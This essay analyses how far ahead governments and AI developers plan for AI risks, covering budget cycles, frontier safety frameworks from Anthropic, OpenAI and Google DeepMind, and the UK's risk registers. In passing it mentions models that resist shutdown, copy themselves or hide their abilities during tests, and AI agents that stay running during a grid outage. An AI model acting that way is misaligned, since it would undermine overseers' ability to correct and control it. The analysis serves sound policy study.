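In 1975, the economist William Nordhaus offered a more general account of political short-termism, a model of the political business cycle. In the model, a government can lower unemployment quickly by stimulating the economy, but the inflation that follows takes longer to appear. Voters judge the government on recent results, so it stimulates the economy before the election and deals with the inflation afterwards. As Nordhaus (1989) summarised it, voters who look backwards give the political system a short time horizon and push the economy towards high inflation.

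The evidence for this theory is poor in established democracies. *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies* (Brender and Drazen, 2005) notes that researchers have found little sign of a regular rise in economic activity before elections. Economists therefore turned to the budget, which governments control more directly. Brender and Drazen examined 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001 to see whether the central government's budget balance worsened in election years, after allowing for growth, trade and the age of the population.

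| Group | Change in budget balance in election years, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| All 68 democracies | −0.35 |
| 36 new democracies | −0.87 |
| 26 new democracies, without the former communist economies | −0.68 |
| 32 old democracies | −0.11 (not statistically significant) |

Almost all of the effect came from countries that had only recently begun to hold competitive elections. Brender and Drazen suggest that voters and journalists in older democracies have learned to spot election-year spending and punish it. But their later review, *Electoral Fiscal Policy in New, Old, and Fragile Democracies* (2007), reports that voters in new democracies don't reward election-year deficits either, so politicians there may be spending to win votes without gaining any.

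The result for old democracies counts against the claim that elections automatically shorten a government's horizon, but it does not settle the matter because the test uses budget totals. A government can take $100 million from flood defences and spend it on disaster relief without changing its deficit. The United States is an old democracy, and its lopsided disaster spending would not show up in Brender and Drazen's figures.

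### Impatience or doubt?

If voters resist paying now for benefits later, the usual explanation is that they care less about the future. Jacobs and Matthews tested this against another explanation, that voters do care about the future but don't believe the government will deliver the benefits.

Their experiment concerned Social Security, the American public pension programme. An early version of the study, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), describes the set-up and the results for the first 1,067 adults. Everyone read a short policy brief saying that the programme would run short of money, forcing a tax rise and a benefit cut of $300 a year each, unless the government made smaller changes immediately. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the crisis was 5, 10 or 40 years away.

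Timing had a moderate effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was about 0.10 higher when the crisis was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away, roughly the difference that a college degree made. Support averaged only 0.40, so most of the opposition had nothing to do with the date. Delay may have a somewhat larger effect than the experiment shows, because people who read "40 years" did not entirely believe it. When asked afterwards when the trouble would start, they gave a median answer of 20 years.

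More importantly, people who trusted the government to use money wisely supported the reform about equally however far off its benefits were, and delay lowered support only among those with little trust. In a summary for general readers, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews add that timing mattered less to respondents who were assured that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping". They found little sign that people objected because they were impatient or expected to die before the benefits arrived.

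This kind of doubt is reasonable. A forty-year plan has more time to go wrong and has to survive perhaps ten presidential elections. Later politicians can spend the savings on something else.

The evidence for distrust is weaker than the evidence for the effect of timing. Jacobs and Matthews assigned dates at random, but they could not assign trust, and people who distrust the government may differ in other relevant ways. In the 2008 results, the reassuring version of the brief raised people's belief that the reform would work by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Not every later experiment has found that trust makes this difference. Bechtel and Mannino also found that patient people were more willing to pay for preparedness, whereas Jacobs and Matthews had looked mainly for indirect signs of impatience. Impatience probably plays some part, but it seems to be a smaller part than most accounts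 of democratic short-termism assume.

The distinction changes what a government should do. If voters are impatient, it has to bring some of the benefits forward or keep the decision away from voters. Telling them that the plan is reliable would achieve nothing, because they don't doubt that it is. If voters doubt the promise, the government has to make it believable. Jacobs and Matthews recommend simple policies that people can understand. In further studies, they found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the money went into a trust fund with a legally fixed purpose. Voters were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, supervised it.

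A trust fund might not work as well for AI. The participants in the pension experiment knew what the crisis was and read a date for it. Someone asked to pay for protection against a loss of control over AI has to believe that the danger is real, that it might arrive within an uncertain number of years, that the safeguard would work, and that the government would keep paying for it. A trust fund helps only with the last of these. It might even backfire if it ties money to a safeguard that the next generation of models makes useless.

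### How long the money lasts

Budgets add further limits. The US Congress approves most of the funding for federal agencies one year at a time, for financial years that begin on 1 October. In most years it misses that deadline, and it then usually passes a stopgap that holds agencies near the previous year's level and restricts new projects. An agency with a new task can therefore lose several months of a twelve-month budget before it may start.

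The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main body for testing advanced models, depends on this process. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In March 2024, more than five months into the financial year, Congress set aside up to $10 million of that year's budget for the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the institute its present name and a new mission that put more emphasis on standards and national security. NIST's research money does not expire at the end of the year, so the center can sign contracts that run past it, but it has no assurance about the next year's money or about its mission.

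Congress looks further ahead when it changes taxes or permanent benefit programmes. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, generally shows their effects over ten years. That is long by the standards of most AI planning, but a programme that costs money in years one to ten and saves it in years eleven to twenty still appears only as a cost. The estimates also cover only the federal budget. If a safeguard prevents $10 billion of damage to private companies, most of that benefit is left out, however many years the estimate covers.

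Britain budgets over longer periods. Its 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years and their investment budgets for four. The four-year plan for the UK AI Security Institute totals £240 million, and ministers added half as much again in October 2026. This funding commitment covers a far longer period than any Congress has made to CAISI.

The European Union sets yearly budgets within a seven-year framework, and the current one covers 2021 to 2027. The framework gives an office stable funding only if someone foresaw that the office would need it. When EU governments agreed on the current framework in 2020, neither ChatGPT nor the AI Office existed. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission set it up in 2024 and drew its operating money largely from an existing digital technology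 programme, which ends with the framework. The Commission proposed the next framework, for 2028 to 2034, in July 2025, so officials had to start guessing at the needs of 2034 nine years ahead.

Short funding periods limit the work AI safety bodies can take on. One year of funding is enough to test a new model before its release and write up the results, but it makes hiring difficult, because specialists can earn several times as much at an AI company and cannot be sure the government job will exist in two years. Four years is long enough to recruit a team, build difficult tests and run them on several generations of models. But if the British institute began work in 2028 on a safeguard that takes four years to complete, its planned funding would run out in March 2030, before the work was finished. No AI safety body has funding that would let it promise, for example, a study that begins with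 schoolchildren who grew up with AI tutors and follows them until they are thirty.

Annual budgets can still support long projects. NASA has operated the two Voyager spacecraft since 1977 on money that Congress approves a year at a time. Each year the case for renewal was easy to make, because the probes were already in space and still sending back data. Supporters of a safeguard that nobody has started yet cannot make that argument.

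## How far ahead do AI companies' safety frameworks look?

AI companies set their own budgets, so they can decide how far ahead to prepare. The leading developers make that decision, mostly implicitly, in their safety frameworks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A risk that companies leave out of their voluntary frameworks can therefore be left out of the law too.

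Companies usually measure how close a danger is by what their models can do, so they don't have to guess when it will arrive. They define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and test how close each model is to them. But safeguards take months or years to build, and a model well below a threshold can soon be followed by one that reaches it.

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy required its tests to leave a buffer for a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The current version gives the example of an ordinary year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At that pace, developers would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months. If progress ran twice as fast, which Anthropic equates with an 81-fold gain in a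 year, the buffer would last only about five months, which is too short to build a safeguard that takes ten.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, saying that thresholds do not naturally fall into levels. Both changes removed a fixed rule for looking ahead.

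### How often Anthropic checks, and what it checks

Anthropic has also lengthened the planned interval between tests of its models from three months to six. It once finished three days late under the three-month schedule. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy history that it made the change to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The shorter interval had pushed staff to spend time running tests that they could have spent improving them. Frequent testing may also leave a developer less time to work out what to test for in the following year.

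Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models that were publicly available on a date up to 30 days before publication, along with any internally used models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The information in the latest report may therefore be seven months old just before the next one comes out. To shorten that gap, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research.

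Anthropic's risk reports mainly cover the present. Each has to include a "looking forward" part, but the policy asks there only for the company's plans to keep monitoring and reducing the risks, not for an estimate of what the risks will be in one year or five. In the *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, the chapter on misaligned models runs to about sixty pages, and roughly one of them is about the future. Most of the rest argues that the existing models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is sensible to establish before releasing a model, but it gives little help to anyone deciding which safeguard to start when safeguards take a long time to build.

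### A roadmap that ends in July 2027

Anthropic puts its plans for future safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 19 October 2026 it listed five dated goals, the last due a little over eight months later.

| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Proposal for governments on independent evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Automatic investigation of attacks that misuse its models | 1 January 2027 |
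| Close monitoring of its own AI development | 1 January 2027 |
| Policy options for controlling the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 |
| A long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic has no current goal for keeping models from becoming misaligned. It retired the old one in October while it considered which goals would be most effective. Some of the work continues, including assessments of models' behaviour, but staff no longer check samples of training data against the company's published principles for its models. Those checks, introduced under the old goal, found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

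In a section of the roadmap dated February 2026, Anthropic calls it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the security improvements are not due until July and are not on the list of what it expects to have finished. If AI does reach that level in early 2027, Anthropic could have AI that dramatically speeds up research for three to six months before its security improvements are complete.

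Anthropic's goal on the pace of AI development has a bigger timing problem. The company promises to publish options for governments by 15 January 2027 or explain why it has not. If the danger arrived on Anthropic's own early date, it would come at about the same time as the options, and a government that liked one of them would still have to pass a law, set up a regulator and hire people.

Anthropic may still plan more than eight months ahead, despite the roadmap's short dates. It uses public deadlines as a "forcing function" to get departments to cooperate on work that may conflict with commercial priorities, and a 2030 deadline would put little pressure on anyone this year. The public roadmap also leaves out some details that employees and the board can see. But the roadmap has no place for a three-year project unless somebody divides it into shorter stages.

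### The isolated networks

Anthropic did try this with one slow safeguard, isolated networks. These have no ordinary connection to the internet, which makes it harder for a well-resourced attacker to steal or alter a model. They are also inconvenient because researchers have to work inside them. Readers can follow the project through the year in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of old roadmap entries.

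On 19 February 2026, Anthropic promised to start one to three "moonshot" security projects by 1 April. One candidate was a very small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. Each project was supposed to answer its main questions within six months.

By 2 April the company had chosen two projects: a prototype of the isolated environment, and a way to prove that an output came from a particular model that nobody had tampered with. It set a deadline of 15 May for an inventory of the parts needed for the isolated environment and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. It warned that it might then set that project aside in favour of other work.

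Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It wanted to use the staff and money for its broader list of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed".

In October Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype and looked into which systems would take longest to change. It had begun routinely using controls from its inventory and planned to run some trained models in isolated environments soon. It had done little on physical security because it had again prioritised other work. Staff had tested how much the isolation would slow researchers down, but Anthropic published no figures and no company-wide timeline.

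Isolated networks lost out as a safeguard because they are slow to build and Anthropic doubted they would be ready in time. In May it was looking one to two years ahead and expected that powerful AI might arrive in that period. A longer horizon would have helped most in 2024, when there was still time to finish the networks. By 2026 it could change the decision only if the networks would still be useful after powerful AI arrived. They probably would be, since a model worth stealing in 2027 is likely to have successors worth stealing in 2029. Planners who ignore the period after powerful AI arrives will undervalue any safeguard that is finished late.

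A simpler explanation for the delay is that Anthropic ranked its security work correctly. Attackers look for the weakest point, and an expensive isolated network is little use if they can get in through an ordinary software flaw. A company with a twenty-year planning horizon might have made the same choice. The delay lasted four and a half months, and Anthropic kept the cheap first stage.

October's progress does not settle whether the doubts in May were justified. Running some work in a prototype is much easier than moving a whole company onto isolated networks, and Anthropic may have been sceptical only about the full move. Outsiders know about the episode only because Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. Its rivals may have postponed similar projects without telling anyone, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic looks less far ahead than they do.

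### A threshold that counts expectations

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to a formal rule for acting early. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

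For the second case, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and with the fastest progress it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough, because doubling the effort does not necessarily double the progress. Adding staff or computers would not count as automation.

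In July 2026 Anthropic ruled out another case, in which progress would have slowed by half without AI tools but the tools keep it level. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the pace itself has not risen. Anthropic would not count this because it wants to catch the start of a process in which faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. It admits this has been hard to define.

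The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic act on a doubling it expects but hasn't yet seen. If it could count only what it had observed, it would have to wait for new models, test them and work out a trend, and by then the research behind those models would be over.

In November the company used that provision. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document Anthropic filed with American regulators before selling shares to the public. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model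 did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Some outsiders think the announcement could have come sooner. Evaluators at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Readers cannot easily check these judgments, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that evaluators found most informative for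 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic does not define how soon an expected doubling must be for the rule to apply. Presumably a doubling expected next month would count and one expected in 2040 would not, but the policy leaves everything in between to judgment. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or give the amount or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, so a reader cannot tell whether the company acted three months or two years early.

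It is also unclear how much the November announcement changed, and Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". Most of what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold was already on its roadmap, and it was not due to monitor its own AI development until January. The policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold, but the announcement may not trigger that rule because it concerned the pace of progress and did not single out a model.

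### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI uses a checklist to decide which risks to prepare for most thoroughly. Its *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025) lists three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The company tests for these abilities and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a threshold. To become a Tracked Category, a risk has to meet all five criteria on the checklist. The table applies the criteria to two invented examples, a sudden attack and a slow-building harm.

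| Criterion | AI helps a small group shut down a national power grid | Doctors who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to diagnose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI's ability to severe harm | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable: tests can closely track the ability behind the harm | Yes, with simulated attacks | Hardly, because the harm depends on years of use |
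| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Yes, if the power stays off for long | Possibly, added up over many years |
| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost, or for those attackers, with the tools of 2021 | Yes, if the group could not have done it before | Partly, since older software can erode skills too |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right | Yes, at once | Neither at first |

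The fifth criterion deals with time, but it does not exclude all slow harms. A harm that takes thirty years meets it if nobody could feasibly reverse the harm. OpenAI included self-improving AI partly for this reason, describing a rapid acceleration in AI abilities as "potentially irremediable".

The loss of medical skill is harder to classify because the answer changes over time. While many older doctors can still diagnose unaided, they can teach younger ones, so the harm can be remedied and the risk fails the test. Once the older doctors have retired, there may be nobody left who can teach them. The risk would then meet the test, but the harm would already have happened. An assessor who asked whether the harm could become irremediable within thirty years might include the risk from the start.

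There is still a reasonable case for the rule. Safeguards before release are expensive and inconvenience everyone who uses the model. If a harm builds slowly and people can repair it, a company can wait for evidence before responding. That works as long as somebody is collecting the evidence and has the authority to act on it, which is uncertain at best for most slow-building harms.

Even without the fifth criterion, the framework would not cover the lost skill, which would still fail the second. The harm is hard to measure before release because it takes so long to appear, so it is artificial to ask whether time or measurability excludes it. A longer horizon would not produce a test, but it might lead the company to pay for the long studies that a test would need.

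OpenAI prepares for some risks it cannot yet measure well, which it groups into five Research Categories. These include models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that hide their abilities during tests, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. The company develops tests for these risks, works out how the harm might happen, and can later promote a category to tracked status. None of the five covers slow-building social harms, though some of those harms are no vaguer than the risks on the list.

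OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of the framework, published in December 2023, and removed it in April 2025. Persuasion therefore no longer had thresholds that could delay a release, but the company said it would still address it through its rules for models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Persuasion fits the five criteria badly because its effects can build up over many conversations and are hard to separate from everything else that shapes people's opinions.

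OpenAI plans for self-improving AI using two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, High, when its effect equals giving every researcher at the company a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI treats this as the point by which it needs to have made significant progress on the large safety and security investments required later. The upper threshold, Critical, is met either by a superhuman research agent or when the company produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that speed for several months. Three months at that speed would equal fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate, so much of the change would have happened before OpenAI could confirm that the second condition had been met.

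OpenAI's framework does not specify safeguards for any Critical level. If a model reaches one, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified them. This protects the public if OpenAI recognises the level in time and keeps its promise, but the company might not start designing the safeguards until a model needs them.

### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind designs its tests to give advance warning of dangerous capabilities. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without stronger safeguards. The company's early-warning evaluations use a lower threshold, so that a model should trigger an alert before it reaches a critical level. The company originally aimed to repeat the evaluations with every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of further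 training progress. The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level had to be wide enough to cover any capabilities a model might gain between evaluations.

That margin covers the time between reviews but not the time needed to prepare a response. If the company needs a year to put its response in place and the margin amounts to four months of progress, the model will reach the critical level eight months before the safeguards are ready. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added another set of levels, called tracked capability levels. Tracking an ability before it becomes critical can give a company more time to prepare, if it starts work when it gets the warning.

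Google DeepMind is also a partial exception to the neglect of gradual harms. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation, covering models that could cause severe harm by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies have similar technology and operate in the same market, yet they made opposite decisions about closely related risks, so neither the speed of the harm nor the difficulty of measuring it can have forced OpenAI's decision.

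The exception is only partial because the definition still requires severe harm in particular settings. It might cover a model that swings an election, but probably not one that makes millions of people slightly worse at weighing evidence over twenty years. Regulation may also have contributed to the change, since two months earlier the EU had published a Code of Practice that names harmful manipulation as one of four risks developers must assess.

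### The EU asks for dates

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with EU law, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Developers divide each severe risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that their models have not yet reached. They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, as set out in Measure 1.1 of the safety and security chapter. They may give a range of dates or a probability for each date. They must explain their assumptions and may draw on forecasts made with other companies.

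The Code's estimate of when a company will reach the next tier adds a date to what the companies' own frameworks mostly describe in terms of ability. The same measure calls for an outline of the safeguards needed at each tier. An official who has both can ask whether the safeguards will be ready in time, although the Code does not explicitly require developers to make that comparison. The estimate covers only the next tier, so a company that expects to pass it in four months can comply without thinking about the year after.

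The public may see little of this. Signatories give their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework predates the Code and attaches no dates to its thresholds. Anthropic's roadmap comes closer by giving "early 2027" as an earliest date, but it includes no probability or latest date and little explanation. Readers can tell from this that some of the company's safeguards might be late, but not how likely that is.

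### When rivals set the deadline

A developer that is willing to pause does not need to look very far ahead. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the original version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Under such a rule, if a safeguard takes four years to develop, the company waits for it. Failing to plan ahead then loses the company four years of business but does not make the public less safe.

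Anthropic made that promise conditional in February 2026, again out of concern that less careful rivals would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it also promises to wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as long as it judges that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

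Competition therefore explains some omissions directly, and it also makes foresight more valuable, because a company that will no longer wait for its safeguards has to start work on them early enough to finish before the danger arrives. The main gaps in the frameworks have different causes, and a longer planning horizon would help with only some of them.

| Gap | Likeliest main cause | Would a longer horizon help? |
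|---|---|---|
| Anthropic does not yet test for automated research in energy, robotics or weapons | Measurability | A little, by allowing time to develop tests |
| Anthropic no longer promises an unconditional pause | Competition | No |
| Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks | More urgent security work, then time | Yes, if it had started years earlier |
| OpenAI's framework leaves out slow-building harms | Measurability and time together | Partly |
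| OpenAI removed persuasion | Unclear, since Google DeepMind included a similar risk | Possibly |
| OpenAI had not specified safeguards for its Critical levels | Time | Yes |

Anthropic's policy also limits its scope by severity, covering only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. The company addresses other harms through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. A gradual harm of moderate size would therefore fall outside the policy even if it were easy to measure and expected soon.

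The missing safeguards for OpenAI's Critical levels are the best evidence in the table for the effect of a short horizon. The company had identified the dangers, defined the abilities and promised to stop if it reached them. Neither measurement problems nor competition would have prevented it from drafting a plan. OpenAI may have thought that a plan written in 2025 would be out of date by the time it was needed, a fair worry in such a fast-changing field. But drafting a plan is a small burden compared with halting development, and some of the slowest work, such as securing buildings and vetting staff, depends less on what the next model can do.

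## How far ahead do governments look when they prepare for AI?

AI companies mostly describe how close a danger is by what their models can do. Governments more often use years, and the UK publishes its figures. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment that departments, councils and emergency services use to plan for disasters. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), came out on 14 July.

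### How British officials score a disaster

For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version once highly unlikely extremes are excluded. The department responsible then estimates how likely that scenario is within the assessment window. It relies on data and modelling for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, it considers the attackers' intent and abilities and the weaknesses of their targets, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023). It then assigns the scenario to one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent.

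Officials also score the damage from 1 to 5, combining seven kinds of harm that include deaths, economic losses and disruption to essential services. The top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed two million. This ceiling matters for loss of control because much of the case for preparing rests on how bad the worst outcomes could be.

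Until 2023, officials assessed all risks over a two-year window. That year they extended the window to five years for accidents and natural hazards, saying they could assess these with confidence further ahead, and kept it at two years for attacks. They also removed chronic risks, such as serious organised crime, from the register to make it easier for emergency planners to use, and promised a separate process for those risks.

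The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, supported the longer window. In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, it asked the government to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years and to include extreme ones. It also pointed out that AI was missing from the acute risks, even though the register described AI as having implications for both acute and chronic risks. The UK government kept both windows in the 2026 edition of the register.

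Extending the window from two years to five has a limited effect on risks that stay about the same from year to year. The 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register adds cyberattacks on data centres, a water company and the police. Officials gave each a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. At a steady rate, that likelihood would rise to 12 to 51 per cent over five years, and some of the attacks would move into the top band. None could move up more than one band, because each band covers likelihoods about five times as high as the band below, and the longer window multiplies a steady risk by at most 2.5.

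The longer window has a different effect on a risk that has not yet begun. It would move risk B, the hypothetical harm that becomes possible only after three years, from no band to the second-highest.

### Loss of control falls between two documents

The government says it added seven risks in 2026. In its guide it describes these:

| New risk | Connection with AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack on data infrastructure | AI can make attacks faster and easier to launch |
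| Cyberattack on water infrastructure | The same |
| Interference in democracy | AI can produce convincing disinformation |
| Digital resilience failure | Slight, since the model for it was the global IT outage of July 2024 |
| Other national disruption to data infrastructure | Indirect, since AI services depend on data centres |
| Serious disruption to the criminal justice system | None stated |
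| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | None stated |

The official announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), also counts seven additions but names cyberattacks on police systems among them, which the guide leaves out. Nobody has explained the mismatch. Loss of control is not an addition on either account. It had no entry of its own in the 2025 edition, so it has none in the 2026 one. (The classified assessment could contain scenarios that the public version leaves out.)

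Five months earlier, in February 2026, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed had asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis replied that the government classes AI as a chronic risk and analyses such risks separately. He added that the science department's own AI risk register does include loss-of-control scenarios, though he didn't describe them. So some officials had already identified the risk, but it was not on the list that emergency planners use.

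The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 covers 26 risks. It gives no likelihood scores, on the grounds that probabilities are less useful for problems that last for years and affect whole systems. Instead, it uses foresight methods, which means constructing several possible futures and working out how to cope with each.

The document includes instructions for organisations to try this themselves. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short stories about how they might combine. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, and companies cannot hire enough people to defend themselves. The group then works through the consequences 2 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 20 years ahead, chooses its three most important responses and considers how to carry them out.

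This approach looks much further ahead than the register does, and it suits a problem for which nobody has good probabilities. But two groups can follow the instructions properly and reach quite different priorities. With no likelihoods to compare, a finance ministry would struggle to choose between the two sets of priorities.

The four-page chapter on AI covers harms including biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses and help with biological weapons. Under the "longer-term" heading, the UK government's analysts discuss unemployment, the loss of skills and an international arms race in AI, and warn that progress could outpace safety measures. The chapter does not mention loss of control, so the minister's answer refers people to a document with the same omission as the register.

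The chapter may also become outdated. The government plans to publish another edition before this Parliament ends, which could be as late as July 2029. The analysts report that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. If that continued for four years, training a model in 2029 would take between 4,000 and 65,000 times as much computing power as in 2025. Growth will presumably slow well before then, but the analysis would still be out of date long before the next edition.

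### What officials have to do about each kind of risk

When a risk is on the register, its lead department must make sure that somebody has planned how to prevent it, respond to it and recover from it. Officials turn the worst cases into planning assumptions and compare the country's abilities with them. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026) says that in 2026 they did this for 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, set up a team to challenge the results. They also recently ran a pandemic exercise and plan to run a home defence exercise in 2027.

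The same progress report has only one paragraph on the chronic risks analysis. The UK government designed the analysis to complement existing plans, and warns that the countermeasures in it may not be current policy. The firmest obligation is for officials working on the register to show how chronic risks worsen emergencies.

| | National Risk Register | Chronic Risks Analysis | Science department's AI risk register |
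|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead | 2 or 5 years | Up to 20 years or more in the exercise, undated in the AI chapter | Not stated |
| Likelihood scores | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Loss of control | No entry | Not in the AI chapter | Included |
| What follows | Lead departments, planning assumptions, capability reviews, exercises | Mainly voluntary use, plus a check on how chronic risks worsen emergencies | Not stated |

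Chronic risks can still attract funding. After an assessment of how the loss of species and ecosystems threatens national security, the government commissioned a three-year research programme on early warning signs. It also funds work on loss of control over AI. In March 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how departments coordinate their preparations for such scenarios. He cited research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but named no coordinating body, lead department or exercise. In a companion answer, he described the government's approach as long-term and said it allowed for very rapid progress. That seems to describe the research fairly, but neither answer shows similar foresight in emergency planning.

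Officials cannot list every possible disaster, so they reasonably prepare for consequences that many disasters share. If AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) shut down the electricity grid, engineers could use the existing plan for a national power cut. But that plan assumes that the cause stops. If the agents are still running when engineers restore the grid, they may have to restore it again the next day, so somebody also has to know how to find the agents and switch them off.

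The government has since moved towards accepting this. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) named loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It said an incident involving AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are built to handle, and that responding would take new skills. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working out what a response should look like. Ministers are also considering how to collect reports of near misses and whether to strengthen a cyber security bill before Parliament. They gave no completion date for any of this work.

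By 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027. The AI Security Institute warned that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

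### Did the window or the label keep it out?

Labelling AI a chronic risk probably had more effect. The government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, and AI agents disabling a hospital network would surely qualify. Officials class climate change as chronic and heatwaves as acute, and they likewise separate antimicrobial resistance from pandemics. But they classed AI as a single chronic risk, without separating out the sudden events it might cause.

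A longer window would not have fixed that, because the register has no window for chronic risks. A low probability would not have been enough to exclude loss of control either. In 2023, officials listed a major outbreak of African horse sickness even though they put it in the lowest probability band, below 0.2 per cent over five years.

A better rival explanation is that loss of control is hard to score. If officials treated it as an accident, they would assess it over five years but have no past disasters to model. If they treated the AI system as an attacker, they would assess it over two years and have to judge a machine's intent. Officials attach a confidence rating to each score, so they could have published one with very low confidence, though a department would understandably prefer not to.

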